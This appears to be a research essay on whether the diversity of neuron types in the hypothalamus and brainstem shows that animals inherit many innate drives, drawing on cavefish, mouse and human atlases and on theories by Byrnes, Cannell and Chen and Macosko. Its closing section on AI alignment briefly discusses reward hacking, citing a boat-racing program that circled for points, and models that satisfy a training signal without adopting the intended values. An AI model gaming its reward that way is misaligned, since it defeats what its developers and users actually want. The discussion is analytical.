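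These results can't rule out new types. *Sensory Input, Sex, and Function Shape Hypothalamic Cell Type Development* divides roughly the same region of the laboratory mouse brain into 147 clusters, nearly three times as many, so one of the 53 clusters could contain a type unique to one deer mouse species. New cell types outside the brain can also affect behaviour. *Comparative analysis of the cellular landscape in mammalian striatum* mentions a recently evolved cell type in the adrenal gland that researchers have linked to parental behaviour in oldfield mice.

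### Cavefish and surface fish

The Mexican tetra is a species of fish with two forms. One lives in rivers, and the other has adapted to dark caves and lost its eyes. Cavefish also sleep less, eat more, and no longer swim in schools or fight as surface fish do. Estimates of when the two forms separated range from about 20,000 to more than 250,000 years ago.

The University of Basel's *Diversity in the brain* (2021) reported that around 10 percent of nerve cell types in the hypothalamus differ between the two forms, which would be a rapid change, but most of those types are not nerve cells. The researchers sorted the hypothalamic cells of both forms into 166 groups, 19 of which occurred in only one form. Twelve of those were blood or immune cells, three were glia (the supporting cells of the brain) and four were neurons. One of the four neuron groups was marked by stress-response genes, so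 it may be a lasting state of a known type.

The same project compared the tetra with the zebrafish, whose ancestors separated from the tetra's more than 150 million years ago. The two species shared 151 of 194 groups of hypothalamic cells. Only 13 of the other 43 were groups of neurons, and some of these may also be cell states that the researchers happened to capture in one species.

The number of neurons in a type changes more readily than the number of types. Alié, Devos and colleagues (2018), in *Developmental evolution of the forebrain in cavefish*, counted the neurons of nine neuropeptide kinds and found that the two forms had different numbers of six. Cavefish have more neurons that make hypocretin, a peptide that promotes wakefulness, and the researchers linked the increase to the fish's greater activity. They traced the increase to changes in chemical signals in the early embryo,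 which suggests that a small genetic change can change the number of neurons in a type.

Atlases of the whole brain show the same pattern. Ricemeyer, Gallman and colleagues (2026), in *Cave adaptation drives coordinated transcriptional remodeling across diverse cell types*, sorted 117,000 nuclei from seven surface fish and nine cavefish into 35 cell types. Seven of the types made up a different share of the brain in the two forms, and every type had some genes whose activity differed. When the team compared two random groups of the fish as a control, it found only three such genes in total. *A comparative brain atlas in the Mexican cavefish identifies widespread changes* also reports differences in cell numbers and gene expression in larvae. Sorting a whole brain into 35 types is too coarse to reveal a new kind of hypothalamic neuron, so the hypothalamus study is the better test of whether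 types have been gained.

Cavefish also bear on Chen and Macosko's claim that types increase faster than neurons in the steering subsystem. *An Adult Brain Atlas Reveals Broad Neuroanatomical Changes* found that the hypothalamus was 85 to 263 percent larger in three cave populations than in surface fish. In the population from the Pachón cave it had 2.85 times the volume. If neurons had increased in proportion and the exponent k were at least one, these fish should have at least 2.85 times as many types. But 147 of the 166 groups occur in both forms. Even if all 19 others belonged to cavefish, their total would be only 13 percent higher:

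166 / 147 ≈ 1.13.

Volume is a rough guide to the number of neurons, and the anatomical study measured few fish. New types may also take longer to evolve than a larger hypothalamus. Still, the hypothalamus seems to have grown mainly by adding neurons to existing types.

### Humans and mice

The main families of neurons are much older than mammals. AZoLifeSciences' *Ancient Genome Duplications Fueled the Evolution of Complex Brains* (2026) describes a comparison of humans, mice, lizards, lampreys and amphioxus, a small invertebrate closely related to vertebrates. Many of the main families in vertebrate brains arose after an ancestor's whole genome was duplicated about 520 million years ago. Extra copies of genes can take on new roles, so over very long periods new neuron types seem to arise along with new genes.

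For the hypothalamus, the best comparison comes from the human HYPOMAP. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* (Tadross, Steuernagel and colleagues, 2025), which presents it, describes neuron types as generally well conserved between humans and mice. The paper compared 413 human clusters of neurons with 320 mouse clusters by the similarity of their average gene expression, but 131 human clusters (32 percent) and 70 mouse clusters (22 percent) had no match.

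Some of the mismatches arose because the two atlases cover slightly different tissue. But in the middle of the hypothalamus, which both atlases sampled well, 30 of 91 human clusters had no mouse counterpart. For example, one group of neurons in the dorsomedial nucleus seems to be more varied in humans than in mice.

A difference in the number of clusters can also result from uneven sampling. The human atlas has one main cluster of AgRP neurons and the mouse atlas has five, but Tadross and colleagues point out that they had 373 human cells in this cluster, compared with 5,244 mouse cells, so mice may not have more types of these hunger neurons.

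Types that match across species can still differ in important ways. Human neurons that make POMC, the protein whose products suppress appetite, often carry receptors for both leptin and GLP-1, a gut hormone that several obesity drugs imitate. In mice, separate populations of POMC neurons carry the two receptors. One human cluster of vasopressin neurons also expresses the gene for oxytocin, although different neurons normally make the two hormones in mice. Littleton and colleagues describe a more basic difference in neurons that make the stress hormone CRH. One group of these neurons in the macaque atlas excites its targets, while the corresponding group in mice inhibits them. Such a change could reverse a neuron's effect on behaviour without changing the number of types.

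### Human social motives

People care about reputation, fairness and the opinion of strangers far more than mice do. If humans and mice share most hypothalamic neuron types, there are two main explanations for this difference.

The first explanation is that humans use old neuron types with new inputs. Mice already have preoptic neurons that respond to isolation and reunion. Humans could have much the same neurons, along with a cortex that can represent a friendship, an insult or a promise. Learning could then connect those representations to the old circuits, just as, in Byrnes's theory, it connects the word "spider" to an inherited flinch. The motive would feel distinctively human even though its inherited part was ordinary for a mammal. On this account, the number of types stays the same because the inherited circuits needed little change.

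Alternatively, humans may have inherited new machinery for social behaviour that the atlases miss. The vpoEN neurons in flies show that one type can connect to different neurons in the two sexes, and the deer mice show that evolution can change behaviour through the number of neurons or the strength of a gene's expression. Some of the unmatched human clusters may also be new types. HYPOMAP would probably miss several kinds of difference, since it includes only 11 adult donors, does not trace connections, and matched the species using only genes found in both.

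Comparisons between closely related species make it quite plausible that inherited behaviour can change without new neuron types. The conservation of types between mice and humans is therefore weak evidence that the two species have the same social drives. It is better evidence against a large set of entirely new neuron types for human social life, although the 30 unmatched clusters could include a few. Mice are also distant relatives of ours. Their lineage separated from ours about 90 million years ago, and the two species behave very differently. A comparison of humans with chimpanzees would be more like the deer-mouse experiment, particularly if it measured the connections and numbers of the same neurons in both species.

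## The argument from cell diversity to rich innate drives

Chen and Macosko, Marblestone and Byrnes all think that animals inherit a large and detailed set of drives. None of them presents the case as a formal argument, but four things have to be true for a count of neuron types to support it:

1. The hypothalamus and brainstem have many more neuron types than their size would suggest.
2. The types reflect inherited differences in circuitry.
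3. Those differences serve distinct functions in behaviour.
4. Many of these functions affect what the animal wants.

If so, inherited motivation involves far more than a few simple rewards. Chen and Macosko depend most on this chain of four claims, because they start from the atlases. Byrnes built his theory mainly on other evidence, and Marblestone cites the atlases to support it. The theory could therefore be right even if one of the four claims is weak.

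### Types and the size of the region

The atlases surprised many neuroscientists by finding the most variety in neuron types in the deep brain. Chen and Macosko recall that Richard Masland, who had classified neurons in the retina, estimated that the cortex might contain as many as 1,000 types. Success in classifying retinal neurons led others to expect at least as much variety in the cortex. Uneven sampling may have changed the size of the difference between the deep brain and the cortex, but it probably didn't create it.

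The comparison with neuron numbers is of limited use, however, because it also depends on the size of the cortex. According to Chen and Macosko, the cortex of our ancestors doubled in size relative to a chimpanzee's within about 6 million years, mainly by adding more cells of existing types. If the deep brain had stayed exactly the same during that time, its share of the brain's neurons would have fallen while its share of the types stayed the same. Its diversity would then have looked more disproportionate, even though our ancestors had gained no new drives.

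The argument is therefore stronger when it uses the number of types rather than the ratio of types to neurons. In the atlas by Yao and colleagues, the families from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain contain 3,875 clusters, which are grouped into 232 subclasses. Both numbers are much larger than a handful, but they differ by a factor of about 17, and the argument doesn't determine which to use.

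### Inherited differences

Neuron types can differ in ways that have little to do with wiring, such as their hormone receptors or how fast they fire. A defender of the argument can reply that these differences are also inherited and that some of them affect behaviour. Other differences do control wiring. In experiments on flies, changing five surface proteins was enough to connect a smell to a circuit with the opposite effect.

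But two types can differ in many genes and still respond to the same signal. Chen and Macosko report that hundreds of cell populations in the steering subsystem carry the receptor for the gut hormone GLP-1. Obesity drugs that imitate this hormone also show promise against addiction. The paper links this to effects in several parts of the brain that change, among other things, aversion to a drug, the urge to relapse and the pleasure of taking the drug. One hormone can apparently adjust many types at once. An inherited rule such as "after a meal, make other rewards less attractive" could therefore be short even if it involves hundreds of types.

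### Distinct functions

Chen and Macosko support the third claim with experiments that link particular cell groups in rodents to thirst, air hunger, itch, nausea and social isolation. Some of this evidence is strong, especially for thirst. However, the study they cite for air hunger examined sensory neurons of the vagus nerve, whose cell bodies lie outside the brain. It shows that specialised neurons affect breathing, but not what the neuron types in the brainstem do.

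Their human examples also vary in how well they support the argument. They list despair, shame, extreme generosity and déjà vu as effects of stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus. The generosity example comes from a series of cases involving Parkinson's disease and dopamine. The déjà vu followed stimulation of the hypothalamus and the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals from the hippocampus. Since the hippocampus belongs to the learning subsystem, the current may have affected memory directly, without involving any innate drive.

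The claim doesn't require a separate function for every type. Several types can contribute to one drive, as they do in thirst, and combinations of types can represent more states than there are types. But Chen and Macosko also assume that steering circuits contain only as much redundancy as they need to survive injury, carry a clear signal and save energy. That assumption is open to doubt because several hypothalamic types produce one defensive response in larval zebrafish.

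### From functions to wants

The retina is a good reason not to treat neuron types as drives. A mouse's retina has around 130 neuron types, which detect such things as edges, colour and movement. Chen and Macosko themselves describe retinal types as performing specific computations. Nobody thinks the retina has drives, so a tissue can have many neuron types simply because its job is complicated.

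The deep brain processes sights in the superior colliculus, sounds in the inferior colliculus and tastes in the medulla. Both colliculi are in the midbrain, which ranked first for diversity in the atlas by Langlieb and colleagues. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone said he would also include navigation in the steering subsystem, because flies have innate circuits that track their heading and the wind's effect on their flight, and mammals probably have something comparable. Sensory and navigation circuits like these are useful to an animal whatever it wants.

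Other types control muscles. Byrnes told Shapira, in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, that the hypothalamus often determines whether it is a good time to laugh or vomit, and groups of cells in the brainstem then activate the muscles in the right order. If that division of labour is typical, many brainstem types belong to the machinery for carrying out a reaction. Of the 3,875 deep clusters, 2,471 come from the families of the midbrain and hindbrain:

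2,471 / 3,875 ≈ 64 percent.

Not all of these handle muscles and senses. The midbrain's dopamine neurons are central to learning from reward, and the parabrachial region in the pons affects appetite. Still, the split suggests that most of the types could be in regions that a count of drives should leave out.

One reply is that the circuits that control the body also affect motivation. Vomiting is a complicated reflex, but people also dislike it and avoid plans that would lead to it. Byrnes infers that the vomiting circuit must connect to the reward function. Similarly, a blocked airway changes the rhythm of breathing and also produces a desperate desire for air.

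This shows that the reward function has many inputs, but each input could be very simple. In Byrnes's account of itching, for example, a small group of brainstem cells has one input, from the skin, and three or four outputs. One output produces the sensation, another makes it hard to think about anything else, and a third signals to the reward function that the itch is bad and relief is good. By the same logic, vomiting might need dozens of cell types to coordinate the muscles and only one to make the experience unpleasant.

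A better reply is that the brain may have many training signals that teach different parts of the learning subsystem. Flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, as Marblestone writes in Asterisk, and each kind sends signals to its own compartment of the mushroom body, the fly's centre for learning associations. In songbirds, such a signal can be elaborate. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises thousands of times, while its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note was closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without trying to improve it.

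On this view, a neuron type can matter for learning even if it has no effect on overall reward. But 20 kinds of dopamine neuron make up only about 0.2 percent of the 8,453 neuron types in the female fly's brain. In mice, the two atlases found 13 and 67 clusters of dopamine neurons. Other neurons can also carry training signals, and each signal depends on further types that calculate it, so the share of types involved in training must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

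A rough formula shows how much depends on this. Suppose that a region has K types, that a share f of them affects what the animal wants, and that each drive uses m types of its own. The number of drives is then

D = K × f / m.

Thirst involves at least half a dozen types, and 14 types send signals directly to the AgRP neurons that promote eating, so m might be between 6 and 15. If only 2 percent of the 3,875 clusters affect motivation and each drive needs 15 of them, the result is

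3,875 × 0.02 / 15 ≈ 5 drives.

If half of them do and each drive needs only six, it is

3,875 × 0.5 / 6 ≈ 323 drives.

If drives share types, both figures would be higher. The same atlas is therefore compatible with a handful of rewards or with hundreds, depending on f. Researchers have tested too few types, and chosen them too selectively, to estimate f.

### A few rewards and a good learner

A short list of rewards can produce a lot of sensible behaviour. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a family of models that combines bodily regulation with learning, reward is whatever brings the body closer to its ideal state. If hᵢ is the current level of a quantity such as water or stored energy, and hᵢ* is its ideal level, the body's distance from the ideal is

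d = √Σ(hᵢ* − hᵢ)²,

and the reward for an action is

r = d(before) − d(after).

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of energy and 4 units short of water. Its distance from the ideal is √(9 + 16) = 5. A meal that restores its energy reduces the distance to 4, for a reward of 1. A drink that restores its water reduces the distance to 3, for a reward of 2, so the animal should drink first. If it had not been thirsty, the same meal would have given a reward of 3. One rule can explain why the value of food depends on hunger and why one need can make another less urgent. The animal learns the rest, including where to find water.

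In the simple model, each additional need requires only a sensor, an ideal level and perhaps a weight. The model could be correct even if the hypothalamus and brainstem had thousands of neuron types, because an animal still needs specialised neurons to measure its blood, release hormones and swallow. But hunger and thirst in mice seem to follow different rules, since the neurons behind them differ in how long their effects last and how unpleasant their activity is. The model also doesn't cover curiosity, fear or care for the young.

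Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, proposes a broader principle in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. An animal can't plan directly for the number of descendants it will leave, because most of the consequences are too distant. But nearly any long-term goal is easier to reach from a position with many options. Evolution could therefore have given animals a general drive to increase their control over the future. Researchers call this quantity empowerment and define it as

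E = max I(A; S),

where A is the sequence of actions an agent takes, S is the state of the world some time later, and I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions. If the world is completely predictable, E is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A mouse in a dead end that could reach two places would have log₂ 2 = 1 bit of empowerment, and a mouse at a junction that could reach 16 would have four.

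Cannell lists examples of programs that maximise approximations of empowerment and have moved to the centres of rooms, used keys, escaped from predators and learned to walk, run and flip, all without a reward for those particular skills. He admits that their worlds are simple, and that the programs often start with a model of how those worlds work. He thinks the human desires for power, knowledge, status and fun come largely from empowerment, and so does curiosity, because an agent has to understand the world before it can control it. He makes exceptions for sexual attraction and the mechanisms behind love, empathy and altruism.

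Byrnes replies, in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*, that an infant can't work out which actions will increase its options, because that depends on situations it will meet years later. He thinks evolution instead supplied many separate drives that tend to increase those options. A fear of heights, for example, keeps an animal from falling off a cliff, even if it doesn't understand how a fall would affect its options. Separate drives are also valuable when a single mistake can be fatal. An animal that had to learn by trial and error which surroundings were safe might starve, freeze or get eaten first.

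Cannell answers that infants already learn to control their limbs through a general signal of this kind. They could learn through the same signal to influence their parents, whose beliefs and moods strongly affect what a child can do. Children would then come to care about status without inheriting a drive for it. This explanation is simple, and it is more plausible for humans, whose parents protect them for years while they learn, than for animals that have to survive alone from birth.

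Some hypothalamic neurons in mice respond to isolation and reunion, though, which suggests that companionship has a dedicated mechanism. Cannell could count this among his exceptions, but each exception adds a reward to the list.

The two also disagree about landscapes. In surveys, people from many countries like pictures with water, trees and open ground. Cannell thinks a general interest in useful information can explain this. Byrnes suspects an inherited preference. He proposes that the superior colliculus, which processes images too coarsely to recognise water or trees as such, calculates some fairly simple function of the image that tended to give high values in good habitats. There is some evidence that it detects human faces in a similarly crude way, by responding to three dark blobs arranged in a triangle. The surveys are unlikely to settle the question, since neither theory makes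 sharp predictions about which pictures people will like.

Byrnes and Cannell are much closer on the overall size of the reward function than their labels suggest. Byrnes proposed that fully describing the human reward function would take something like thousands of lines of pseudocode, an informal outline of a computer program, and Cannell said that this sounded reasonable. Five thousand lines of 50 characters each would take up 250 kilobytes as ordinary text. That is less than half a percent of the 60 to 75 megabytes that the functional part of the human genome could hold, although DNA and pseudocode describe things in very different ways.

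Byrnes and Cannell differ more over social instincts. Byrnes expects about 30 separate innate reactions and guesses that Cannell expects about five. At 6 to 15 types each, 30 reactions would need 180 to 450 types, or 5 to 12 percent of the deep brain's clusters. Five reactions would need 30 to 75 types. Either number would fit easily within the atlas, so counting types can't show which estimate is right.

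### How an innate rule can use a learned idea

However many innate drives an animal has, the genome can't define them in terms of concepts the animal has yet to learn. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, makes this point in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*. Researchers find it hard to locate the concept of a tree in a trained artificial network. Specifying the location of a person's concept of death in the genome would be similarly hard, because the concept probably doesn't form in a predictable place in the brain. The genome therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and produces fear. Turner concludes that the genome can't directly encode many human values.

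This limits what even a very diverse steering subsystem could do. Evolution can wire a neuron type to respond to a dark shape, a salty taste or a gentle touch, but not to debt, fame or a broken promise, even though people care a great deal about all three.

Byrnes accepts that the brain faces this problem and proposes a solution. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 6. Big picture of motivation*, he describes Thought Assessors, circuits that learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. He places them in the learning subsystem, mainly in and around the striatum. The process has five steps:

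1. The cortex produces a thought, such as a plan to eat some sweets.
2. Each Thought Assessor uses the activity in the cortex to predict one innate signal. One might predict a sweet taste, while others predict goosebumps or crying. Another predicts how good or bad the thought is overall.
3. The steering subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about hunger, pain and other conditions. Its inherited circuits then trigger any bodily reactions and give the thought a final value.
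4. If the value is high, the thought persists and can guide behaviour. If it is low, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
5. The steering subsystem sends signals back to the Thought Assessors, and each one corrects its prediction.

Byrnes doesn't commit himself to a formula, but a very simple Thought Assessor could calculate its prediction as

p = Σwᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the activity of a neuron in the cortex and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. After each experience, the connection would change by

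Δwᵢ = η(y − p)xᵢ,

where y is the signal that the steering subsystem actually sent and η is the learning rate. Take his example of kittens shivering in the rain. Suppose that one cortical neuron has come to represent them, that its connection to the crying assessor starts at zero, and that η is 0.5. If the person cries (y = 1) each time the neuron is active (x = 1), the prediction rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875. Eventually the person can bring on tears just by imagining the kittens. No inherited instruction mentions kittens, and none has to say which neuron will represent them.

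Separate predictions also let an animal change its response to a cue without new experience. Byrnes cites an experiment in which rats learned that a cue preceded a squirt of unpleasantly salty water and began to avoid the cue. When the researchers deprived them of salt for the first time, the rats approached it eagerly. A single learned value would have kept them away. But if one Thought Assessor predicts the taste of salt, inherited circuits can combine that prediction with the body's need for salt and override the old value. The result fits the theory well, though a brain that could remember the taste and reevaluate it might produce the same behavior without a dedicated salt predictor.

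An inherited rule short enough to state in one sentence could give rise to an adult's extremely complicated sense of humour. Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, explains Byrnes's hypothesis that the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as when a playmate bats at it. For a baby, tickling and peekaboo meet that condition. In this account, a Thought Assessor then learns which situations lead to laughter, and as the child's understanding grows, these come to include awkward remarks and jokes.

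Embarrassment might develop in a similar way. Marblestone told Patel that he would feel ashamed if he misdescribed the theories of the AI researcher Yann LeCun while LeCun was listening. Neither LeCun nor podcasts existed when shame evolved, but evolution could have produced rough cues for friendliness and high status. The neurons that help predict those cues would then become connected to the innate reaction of shame.

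A 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman, which Marblestone also describes, applies the same principle to vision. It starts with a crude innate detector for events in which one thing sets another in motion. The source of the motion is usually a hand, so the system can use the detector to learn what hands look like. People tend to look at their hands, so with a crude innate detector for faces as well, the system can learn where people are looking and begin to learn about their attention.

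If human values develop this way, we can infer little from their richness about the length of the inherited instructions. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode, while describing everything an adult likes and wants would take millions or billions. Adult values could therefore be intricate even if the set of innate rewards is small, and the subtlety of human morality does not show that we have a long list of moral instincts.

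But the theory does require a fair amount of inherited machinery. Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors, each trained by a different signal. The neuron types that control goosebumps, flinching and tears would then have a role in learning, which would partly answer the objection that they have nothing to do with motivation. This would also fit the diversity of cell types in the deep brain. However, the number of Thought Assessors is only his estimate, so it can't independently support the argument from cell types. The best evidence for such an arrangement still comes from the fly, which has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron.

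### The inference for AI

Chen and Macosko also compare language models to the learning subsystem, because both improve mainly by getting larger and learning more. Developers usually work on a model's goals after this learning, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they prefer, and its scores become the reward for further training. Evolution, by contrast, produced many drives that oppose and restrain each other. Chen and Macosko therefore suggest that the alignment problem may be one of "architectural under-specification", in which developers give powerful learners objectives that are too simple.

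One of the paper's examples supports this. A program trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly and collect power-ups because that scored more than finishing the race. The reward left out something the designers cared about, and a more complete reward might have prevented the problem.

The paper's biological examples suggest the opposite. Caribou time their migration by day length, while the plants they eat respond to temperature. As the climate warms, the plants grow earlier and the caribou arrive too late. Humans have many neuron types for hunger, fullness, taste and nausea, but still eat too much refined sugar. Social media exploits the desire for approval in much the same way. These drives misfire because each relies on a cue that no longer goes along with something useful. Adding more drives would help only if the new ones relied on better cues.

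Opposing drives may still limit the damage. Someone who loves sugar also gets full, worries about their health and wants to spend time with friends, so the craving rarely takes over their life. An AI system that pursued a single score would have no such restraint. This idea is the most promising part of Chen and Macosko's suggestion, but researchers can't test it by studying neuron types. They would have to train similar systems, some with one reward and others with several opposing ones, and compare how they behave in unfamiliar situations.

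A detailed set of drives also doesn't guarantee good behaviour towards others. In his conversation with Shapira, Byrnes pointed to high-functioning psychopaths, who understand other people well but don't share most people's motives. There is no reason to think they are missing many neuron types. The strength of particular drives probably matters more than the number of drives.

Current AI objectives are also probably not especially thin. The network that scores answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback can have billions of parameters, and it captures many human preferences, though imperfectly. Developers also write long descriptions of how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec combines firm rules with broader principles and defaults, so it leaves many cases to the model's judgement, whereas Chen and Macosko believe that evolution had to deal with each situation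 separately.

Developers have to turn a written specification into a training signal, though, and a model may learn to satisfy that signal without adopting the values in the specification. The boat-racing program failed in this way, and a longer specification would not necessarily prevent a similar failure.

Developers have one advantage over evolution: by the time they train a language model to follow a specification, it has already learned what "honesty" means from human writing. A genome can't refer to honesty, because no brain has learned the concept when development begins, so evolution had to work with simple cues such as tastes, touches and dark blobs. Developers may therefore need far fewer crude detectors than an animal does. But a model can understand honesty and still have no inclination to be honest, just as the psychopaths Byrnes describes can understand kindness without being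 inclined to be kind.
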